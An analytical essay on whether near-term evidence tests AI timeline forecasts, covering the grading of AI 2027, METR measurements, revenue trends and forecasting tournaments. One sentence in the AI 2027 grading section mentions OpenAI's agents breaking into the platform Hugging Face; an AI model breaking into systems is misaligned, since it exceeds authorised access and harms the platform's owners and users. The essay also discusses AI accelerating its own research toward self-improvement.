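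One critic had objected that a bet gives no epistemic credit until somebody wins it, which for AI may be dangerously late. This bet gave feedback in under a year, because one of the losers was willing to admit they were likely to lose. But Barnett learned mostly about the tests. In a retrospective he called nearly all seven predictions poor. Random guessing already scores 25% on MMLU, some APPS problems accept programs that are wrong, and the computing power used in training had been doubling every six months, fast enough to pass the threshold in another three and a half years. He still defended only the dishwashing robot prediction. About three years after the offer, AI had met all the test milestones, but neither of the two involving physical machines.

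The concession showed much less about when transformative AI will arrive. In *Updating my AI timelines*, Barnett (2022) had already moved his median to 2047, with about 2035 as the most likely year. He defined the event as world output growing by more than 30% in a year, or something equally significant. His reasons included his experience with ChatGPT, the 2037 median from a model he had built, and a new belief that regulation would delay AI by 3 to 10 years instead of 20. After he conceded, a reader argued that he should now accept the original post's timeline of three to seven years. Barnett disagreed because he still expected regulation, wars and other setbacks to slow the transformation of the economy, although he had moved his date for AI that does very well on college exams from about 2030 to 2025.

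Barnett's position is consistent. Suppose someone with short timelines had given a 90% chance to two or more milestones being met by 2026. Barnett had accepted even odds, so he presumably put the chance below 50%, and the early success favours the other person by at least 1.8 to 1. But a third person who expected AI to pass the tests quickly and the economy to change slowly would also have said 90%, so the result can't count against them.

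### AI 2027 and the pace multiplier

A bet like this produces one result for a mixed list of events. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, which contains far more to check. It is a detailed story in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027 and AI becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the authors, said that detail makes a story less likely to come true but gives people specific claims to discuss. The story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

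Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the first nine months in February 2026. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) sets out their method in four steps:

1. Write a concrete account of how the future will go.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly following it and, if they are, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the account.
4. Speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match.

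The third step produces a pace multiplier, which is 1 if events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 if they are moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in early April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, and OpenAI had reached it by October. Growth that took two or three months in the scenario therefore took about six in reality, a pace of between a third and a half. Lifland later gave the official figure as 44%.

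| Area | What *AI 2027* predicted | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding test (SWE-bench Verified) | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% | well behind |
| Length of coding tasks AI can do | growth on a plotted curve | slower than the curve as plotted, on pace with the corrected one | 66% or 104% |
| Revenue and valuation of the leading company | $18 billion a year; $500 billion by June | about $20 billion a year; $500 billion by October | 80% |
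| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | a rise during 2025 | about the level the authors had assumed at the start | 17% |
| Computing power | continued growth | mostly on pace, though perhaps no larger training run | near 100% |

The 80% is the average of the valuation and revenue grades, so revenue alone must have been running at about 116% of the predicted pace.

Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's speed. They averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These are higher because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where the scenario had done well. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't want nearly half of the grade to depend on computing power, because they are mostly uncertain about how capable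 AI becomes with a given amount of it. That is a good reason, but other forecasters could reasonably have weighted the predictions differently.

### Turning the pace into dates

To rescale a date, a forecaster divides its distance from the start of the scenario by the pace:

new wait = months into the scenario / pace

In *AI 2027*, the takeoff from coding automation to superintelligence runs through 2027, from about month 21 to month 33. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would run from about month 32 to month 51, or December 2027 to June 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected growth in training budgets and the number of human researchers to slow.

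On 16 August 2026, the AI Futures Project published its second timelines update since then, with Halstead as the third author. The three regraded the scenario and found that progress was running at roughly 70–90% of its pace, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. They also calculated when the Automated Coder would arrive, meaning AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. At 75% of the scenario's pace it would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Both dates are consistent with the Automated Coder arriving at the end of 2026 in the original scenario, about 20 months after the story begins.

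| Pace | Automated Coder, month 20 | Superintelligence, month 33 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | January 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | October 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | June 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | February 2027 | April 2028 |

With the February data, the choice of average therefore moves the Automated Coder by 11 months, from March 2027 at a pace of 84% to February 2028 at 58%. The date also depends on the choice of milestone. In April 2026, the authors had said that a 65% pace would bring the Automated Coder in 2028, not late 2027. That would fit if they were counting from March 2027, when a slightly stronger "superhuman coder" appears in the story. At that pace, moving a milestone by three months in the scenario moves the rescaled date by almost five.

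An average since April 2025 also hides recent changes in pace. If events moved at 65% of the story's pace for the nine months to the end of 2025, they covered 5.9 months of the story. If they averaged 75% over the sixteen and a half months to mid-August 2026, they covered 12.4 months. They would then have covered 6.5 months of the story in the last 7.5 months, a pace of 87%. If that recent pace continues, the Automated Coder comes forward to about May 2027. However, the two gradings used different lists of predictions, so some of the apparent acceleration may have come from the change of list.

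### How the authors changed their minds

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Among other changes, they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping researchers. Some news reports presented the later dates as a sudden retreat. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their medians had moved gradually.

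In April 2026 Kokotajlo brought his median forward to mid-2028, and Lifland brought his forward to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed this mainly to faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. METR had revised its measurements, and the new models Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

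Kokotajlo made another change that was closer to a judgement than a measurement. He had thought an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he reduced this to one year. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, AI would reach the shorter target about six months sooner. By that simple calculation, this judgement accounts for roughly a third of his 18-month revision.

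The forecasters' timelines shortened only slightly in August. Kokotajlo compared three ways of predicting the Automated Coder, based on task length, AI's help with coding, and company revenue. He was struck that they gave nearly the same date. He moved his forecast one month earlier because of the *AI 2027* grading. By November, Lifland and colleagues reported, all three expected the more advanced Superhuman AI Researcher, probably in 2027.

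The agreement between methods is less reassuring than it looks. Task length, revenue and AI's help with research were also graded, so an error in one of them can affect both the grade and the forecast that seems to confirm it. The same three people also chose the inputs. They said that they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but that Lifland had seen the output of a simple version of the coding model before setting his numbers.

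### Marking one's own work

Forecasters who grade themselves have many chances to be generous, especially when their predictions are in words rather than numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of their predictions of this kind to be on pace. They admitted that one, about how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true when they published it. In the story, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real gap at zero to two months, but a reader complained that they hadn't named the leader, so nobody else could check the estimate. They also predicted that companies would "frequently" update their models. The same reader had taken this to mean every day or week and would have given the prediction a B at best.

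They graded some of the numbers more strictly. When they wrote the scenario, they overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research, and they didn't correct that starting point when they graded the result. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI makes research 1.3 times as fast and predicts that it will be 1.5 times as fast in nine months. The forecaster later decides that the true figures were 1.1 at the start and 1.3 at the end. The increase matches the prediction, but measured from the original estimate of 1.3, there was no progress.

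This mostly explains the 17% grade, which the blog Second Thoughts first interpreted as AI giving researchers only 17% of the predicted speed-up. Kokotajlo replied that the slope was about right but the whole line was too high. Lifland made the same point but wrote that progress was "17% slower" than predicted, which would be a pace of 83%. Raising this one grade from 17% to 100% would add about 17 points to an average of five equally weighted categories, so readers need to know whether a low grade reflects an error in the starting level or in the rate of progress. Overestimating the present level is still an error, and it means the Automated Coder is further away than the scenario implied.

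The August grading omitted the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. One of these was the SWE-bench forecast, a bad miss, so leaving it out raises the grade, though retiring old predictions makes sense when the question is how fast AI is moving now. The authors also considered removing their worst category, public awareness of AI, because awareness doesn't make AI improve faster. Removing it would have shortened the method's timeline. The argument is sound, but it would have been more convincing if they had made it before they knew the result. One reader thought the awareness prediction had failed in spirit as well, because the public had paid little attention when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The authors agreed that people should trust the survey they had chosen in advance over their own impression that interest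 was growing.

A separate problem with benchmarks is that scores can't rise above 100%. Once the best models score near the top of a test, it can't show that progress is ahead of schedule, however quickly AI is improving. *AI 2027* contains no predictions about the harder tests of 2026 because they didn't exist when it was written.

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by publishing the categories, weights and formula with the scenario, and by asking someone else to grade the predictions. They would still have to decide what to do when a company stops reporting a number or a test becomes too easy. Lifland and Kokotajlo did put every quantitative prediction and result in a public spreadsheet, which lets critics try different weights.

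### Can a steady pace predict an acceleration?

Rescaling lengthens every remaining interval in the scenario by the same factor. At 65%, the scenario's 12-month takeoff becomes 18 months. In February, Kokotajlo's own median for the takeoff was about a year and Lifland's was about two, so neither adopted the rescaled figure.

They had good reason not to. The story accelerates in 2027 because AI takes over AI research, and the length of the takeoff depends on how much that speeds up research. Two worlds could both follow the scenario at 75% speed until the Automated Coder arrives, and then diverge. In one, automated coders make research five times as fast. In the other, researchers still have to wait for computing power to run experiments, so research speeds up by only 50%. Both worlds would get the same grades until the Automated Coder arrives, so a grade from 2025 is weak evidence about which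 one we live in. A reader of Second Thoughts raised a broader version of this objection, arguing that *AI 2027* is really two stories, an ordinary one until early 2027 and then a massive leap, and that success in the first doesn't imply the second.

The pace can also change for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of AI capability had accelerated since 2023. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as older ones. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies spend a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that has helped drive recent gains. A forecaster who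 assumed that the pace in the middle of such a surge would last five more years would predict dates that are too early.

This weakness matters less for near-term milestones. A 75% pace is reasonable evidence about the Automated Coder, which depends mostly on trends that the grading has already measured, but it is much weaker evidence about superintelligence.

### The length of tasks AI can do

Each indicator behind these forecasts has a different weakness. The coding time horizon influenced Kokotajlo and Lifland most in early 2026. METR estimates it by timing human experts on software tasks and finding the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time for a stricter version. Unlike a percentage score, it has no ceiling, and it gives a trend to extrapolate. According to *METR Time Horizons*, its growth rose from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a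 year, which means it doubles roughly every three and a half months.

But nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, and *AI 2027* doubts whether any finite number is right. It also disagrees with others about whether the trend will bend upwards, which it might because an AI that can reliably do a year's work may not find two years' work much harder. The two pace figures in February's table came from different curves, because one curve was originally plotted wrongly. The April 2025 model for *AI 2027*, run at the scenario's speed, gives an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. A newer model, adjusted by hand to follow the same scenario, gives about a year. An AI with a horizon of two months would be far ahead of the first curve and far behind the second.

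The measurements are also imprecise. METR's range of 5.3 to 66 hours in early 2026 covers more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

### Revenue and paid work

Revenue is easier to observe and harder to fake than a benchmark score. It shows that customers find AI useful enough to pay for, including in jobs that no test covers. *AI 2027* has the leading company reaching $55 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and as of February 2026, revenue was the clearest case of real progress being faster than the scenario.

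Revenue is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows how much revenue AGI would bring in. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a deliberately simple extrapolation. Leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and if that kept growing 4.1 times annually, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Growth in every earlier technology industry eventually slowed, however. If it slowed to 3 times a year here, the date would be late 2033, and at 2 times a year it would be 2038. Revenue also depends on prices, competition, and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers instead of training new models, none of which is a good measure of how capable the AI is.

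Second Thoughts observes that AI revenue is enormous for such a young industry but small compared with what benchmark scores seem to suggest. The blog attributes the gap to slow adoption by businesses and to AI being less reliable in ordinary work than on tests. If so, revenue may lag well behind capability, and a forecaster who waits for revenue to rise will notice an advance late.

Valuations are even less steady, because they change when investors agree on a new price. The 44% pace from February was out of date within months. By spring 2026, Lifland thought valuations were about on trend, near the scenario's $1 trillion for April.

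The Remote Labor Index tests paid work more directly. It measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

This is strong evidence against the view that AI would stay useless for complete jobs outside coding. It is less helpful for predicting when all remote work will be automated. The score rose by about 39 points in 13 months. If it kept rising by three points a month, it would reach 100% in mid-2028. If it kept multiplying at the same rate, it would get there in about four months. If growth slowed near the top, the score might pass 90% in the autumn of 2027, and the hardest projects might then take years. Two scores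 aren't enough to tell which is right, and models available in the same month scored 21% and 41%, so the trend depends heavily on a single release. The test also leaves out much of what employees do, such as working with colleagues for months or deciding which project to start. Nor can anyone measure progress on the index against predictions in *AI 2027*, which came out six months before the index.

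### How much AI speeds up AI research

This indicator is the closest to what drives the scenario's takeoff, and the hardest to measure. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. METR tried again with newer tools and estimated speed-ups of 4% to 20%, which it considers too low. METR (2026) explained that developers kept tasks out of the study because they expected AI to speed them up, and that many now run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measures how much they get done.

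People's own estimates are much higher. In one survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median answer was that AI doubled their coding speed, and by April 2026 the average answer was fourfold. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of such a survey and found it provided little evidence about risk, because of the small sample, the framing of the questions, and earlier research showing that people judge their own speed-up badly.

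The disagreement greatly affects the predicted dates. In August, Kokotajlo used a simple model in which the coding speed-up factor minus 1 doubles every five months until coding is 20 times as fast. He takes that speed to be the level of an Automated Coder.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Automated Coder, doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times (bottom of METR's range) | 8.9 | spring 2030 |
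| 2 times (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 4.2 | spring 2028 |
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff) | 2.7 | autumn 2027 |

A third approach is to infer the speed-up from output. Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that under standard economic assumptions this implies a speed-up of more than 2 for individual researchers. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and each project still needs the same mix of coding and other work, then even instant coding could only double the number of projects, and so the amount of code. An eightfold increase means that researchers are using code in place of other work, or that much of the new code is less valuable than the old. One reader supported the second explanation, reporting that easier coding had let a team test more product ideas, but that the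 team found good ones about as often as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

The best recent evidence comes from METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, which measured how fast the company's models were improving rather than how fast its staff felt they were working. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR tentatively credits AI with 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, AI alone would have raised the rate by 80% of 0.9, to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

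In *AI 2027*, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's figure isn't quite comparable, since it covers improvement from all sources, including extra computing power. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers METR's result several months ahead of the scenario. The category graded lowest in February, which matters most for a takeoff, may therefore now be on schedule or early.

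Companies' own descriptions need careful reading. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly described AI as having sped up its research substantially, but less than twofold. Using figures from the private version of Anthropic's report, METR calculated 1.97 for one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's statement was true, but "about two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

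Google DeepMind has given two very different impressions of its progress. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research, although AI was automating parts of the work. Decrypt reported that month that the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and that people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that the lab had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and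 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

Both accounts could be true. AI might do a growing share of the work while overall progress stays at its old rate, because each further improvement has become harder to find. Things may also have changed in the few weeks between the two statements, though that is a short time. The October report is better evidence for grading a forecast because it describes a measured rate of progress. More frequent releases don't show that each model is a bigger advance. The difference between Google and Anthropic may also be real. *AI 2027* describes the leading company, so its grade for 2026 depends partly on which company the grader thinks is in the lead.

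## Whether near-term results show who is right about the long run

Lifland and Kokotajlo's grades for the early milestones of *AI 2027* are evidence about the accuracy of its later dates only if forecasters who do well on early questions also do well on distant ones. Nobody can check that for transformative AI until it arrives. Researchers have instead compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their long-run views and scored predictions that specialists in other fields made decades ago.

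### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 172 questions. Some were about the next few years, and others were about the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

AI progress surprised both groups, and superforecasters more than experts. The probabilities below are the ones each group had given to what then happened.

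| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio favouring experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four happened at least partly because language models improved faster than people expected. If that is the whole reason, the four together are only slightly stronger evidence than the Olympiad result alone, which favours the experts by 3.7 to 1.

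Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

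The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

### What a correlation near zero can support

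The Forecasting Research Institute then compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. Every correlation was close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result is limited evidence because the study could have missed a real relationship. With 169 people and no true relationship, the measured correlation would fall between −0.15 and 0.15 about 95% of the time. Scores on 38 questions also contain a lot of luck, which makes real correlations look weaker. If only a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15, at the edge of what the study could detect.

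Mixing subjects weakens the test further. Someone who expected every technology to advance quickly would have done well on AI and badly on carbon capture, and a combined score would hide both results. The AI questions are more relevant to AI timelines, but there are few of them and their outcomes mostly reflect the same surprise.

The correlation also doesn't measure whether skill carries over to the long run. Suppose skill does carry over, and the best estimate of long-run risk is near the middle of the range people gave. Accurate forecasters would then cluster near the middle, inaccurate ones would be scattered on both sides, and the correlation would be zero. A more revealing test would be whether accurate forecasters disagree with each other less than inaccurate ones do.

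The result does mean that neither superforecasters with low estimates of AI risk nor worried experts with high ones can cite overall accuracy on these 38 tournament questions as a reason to trust their side.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, which helps to explain the missing correlation. If people who disagree about 2100 give much the same answers about 2025, the results in 2025 can't show which of them is right. The paper suggests that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when embarrassing feedback is far away. That may be true, but a worried expert could reply that they never expected dangerous AI in the first three years, so moderate short-run forecasts were what their view implied.

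### Similar scores for people with different timelines

A survey by AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public, offers a more direct comparison. At the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of the year, and Epoch AI analysed their answers.

| Measure | Starting level | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
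| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

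The median forecasts for benchmarks were good, apart from Cybench. People could also give a range they were 80% sure contained the answer. About 77% of the ranges for these seven questions did, which is close to perfect calibration, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did. Some of the revenue error came from the $4.7 billion starting level, which was several months old. Even so, a forecaster who assumed that revenue would triple from the correct $6.4 billion would have said $19 billion.

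Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). This group averaged −0.014 on the five benchmarks, and those who expected it later averaged +0.059, where higher is better. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so the gap is tiny, and it could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

The groups' predictions did differ. On FrontierMath, for example, people with short timelines tended to predict higher scores. But the result fell almost exactly on the overall median, so neither group was much more accurate. The later group also contained few sceptics. Since 90% of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040, about four-fifths of the later group expected it in the 2030s. The survey therefore can't show how people who expect it in 2060 would have scored.

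Even a survey full of sceptics might not have shown which side was right about the long run, because people can agree on what benchmark scores to expect and disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median for AGI was then about 2031, and Erdil, who has argued publicly that it is decades away. They differ crucially on how much a high benchmark score indicates progress towards AI that can do all human work. If both correctly predict the same score, their forecasts are equally accurate and they still disagree about when AGI will arrive.

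Revenue might have distinguished the two groups better, but the comparison covered only benchmarks. Revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, which is evidence against the view that benchmarks exaggerate AI's usefulness, because someone with that view should have expected revenue to lag behind benchmark scores. The evidence is modest, since revenue is a poor guide to AGI. The AI Futures Project and AI Digest have repeated the exercise for 2026, so a second year of results is nearly due.

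### Forecasts made ten years ahead or more

Evidence from other subjects might show how quickly forecasts become less accurate as they look further ahead. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, looked for such evidence in old forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from them.

Many past long-range forecasts were too vague to grade. A 1964 forecast said that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of people aged 14 or over in the United States at about 232 million by 2000, but a later study found two sources for the actual figure that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. Most forecasters gave no probabilities.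 Few studies compared the forecasts with a simple baseline, so a high success rate might only mean that the questions were easy. The research on superforecasters was little help in judging long-range forecasts, since most of the questions in their forecasting tournament were about events one to six months ahead.

The best evidence since then comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which countries' borders would change. By 2022 he could score the forecasts for all three horizons.

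On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for other well-educated forecasters. The specialists also beat a rule that used the true frequency of new nuclear powers, which nobody could have known in advance. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could be chance. As forecasts looked further ahead, errors grew 2.5 times faster on borders than on nuclear weapons.

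Expertise can still help with forecasts 25 years ahead on some subjects, and accuracy held up better on the subject where specialists already had an edge. This is the most encouraging evidence that a good early record predicts later accuracy. But it comes from only 13 forecasters in 1988, four of them specialists, and 34 in 1997, eleven of them specialists in nuclear weapons. They spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Anyone forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons in 1988 could study countries that had already built them, but there are no earlier cases of transformative AI to study.

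The same study shows that a good record can be unhelpful even when it reflects skill. In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, and the others put it at 18%. None was used, so the specialists scored better. But for the next 100 years the two groups gave 40% and 42%, so knowing which group to trust makes almost no difference to the long-run estimate. A nuclear war before 2007 would also have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the others.

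Tetlock and colleagues expect both believers and sceptics about long-range forecasting to explain away the results of their study, because neither side said in advance how much any result would change its mind. They propose that rival schools negotiate such commitments beforehand. For AI timelines, the rivals would need to find questions that resolve early and on which they give clearly different probabilities.

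### How well a question separates two views

An onlooker can apply a likelihood ratio only once the outcome is known. Before then, we can calculate how much a question should tell us on average. Suppose one view gives an indicator probability p, a rival view gives it q, and the first view is right. The expected information is

I = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, measured in nats. Nats from independent questions add up. Each 0.69 nats doubles the odds in favour of the correct view, and 2.3 nats multiplies them by ten.

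If an indicator has a probability of 80% under one view and 70% under the other, the log likelihood ratio is ln(0.8/0.7) = 0.134 when it happens and ln(0.2/0.3) = −0.405 when it doesn't. The expected information if the first view is right is 0.8 × 0.134 − 0.2 × 0.405, or about 0.03 nats. For an indicator with probabilities of 60% and 10%, the same calculation gives 0.6 × 1.792 − 0.4 × 0.811, or about 0.75 nats.

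| Question | First view | Rival view | Expected information if the first view is right | Similar independent questions needed for odds of 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild disagreement | 80% | 70% | 0.03 nats | about 90 |
| Strong disagreement | 60% | 10% | 0.75 nats | about 3 |
| Olympiad gold (experts, superforecasters) | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.05 nats | about 44 |
| Nick Bostrom says by 2030 that AGI exists (experts, superforecasters) | 9% | 1% | 0.12 nats | about 19 |

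The last two rows come from the 2022 tournament. Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on AI risk, judges its AGI question. Both questions looked fairly uninformative in advance because both groups thought the answer would probably be no. The Olympiad result was worth 1.3 nats because the answer was yes. If Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030, the evidence will favor the experts 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

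The expected information also depends on which view is right. With probabilities of 60% under the first view and 10% under the rival, it is 0.75 nats if the first view is correct and 0.55 if the rival is. The calculation also needs both sides to publish their probabilities before the answer is known, which people with opposing timelines rarely do for the same question.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

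Expected information helps an onlooker decide between two forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute has worked on the related problem of how much the answer to an early question would change one person's estimate of a distant event. Its measure, the value of information, accounts for both the size of the change and the chance of each answer.

In one of the institute's examples, a person gives AI a 25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. They see a 20% chance of an event by 2030 that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, their estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 25%, as it must be for anyone who is consistent.

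We can judge how useful that question is by how much its answer should reduce this person's uncertainty about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. A standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability p is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is zero when the outcome is certain. This person's uncertainty starts at 0.562, and they expect it to fall to 0.533 once they learn the answer, a reduction of about 5%.

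McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for questions with high values. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with definite resolution rules. Eight superforecasters then gave a probability for each event and said how their estimate of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen.

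The researchers compared the new questions with the AI questions that had the most forecasters on two popular forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the platform ones (p = 0.025). The most informative of all the new questions, about large-scale deaths from AI and an ineffective response, was 6.3% as informative as an oracle. A platform question on whether machines would match human intelligence was 0.14% as informative as an oracle.

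That comparison is less damning for the platforms than it sounds, because their users choose questions that interest them for their own sake. It also rests on eight people who thought extinction unlikely, and until the questions resolve, nobody can check whether they would change their minds as they said. The process was expensive, and the researchers think future versions should use shorter interviews and fewer questions.

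The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if, by 2030, AI systems did something like freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. A reader discussing the report on the Effective Altruism Forum was surprised, since such a warning might frighten governments into acting and so reduce the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question of this kind, and that in another of its studies, worried participants said escalating disasters would lower their estimates. People who agree that an event matters may therefore disagree about whether it raises or lowers the risk, and they need to say which they expect before it happens.

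### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* tested whether questions that resolve early could reduce disagreement between people with opposing views. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for "cruxes", which are questions whose answers would change their minds. The questions were mostly due to resolve by 2030. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

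The sceptics' median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

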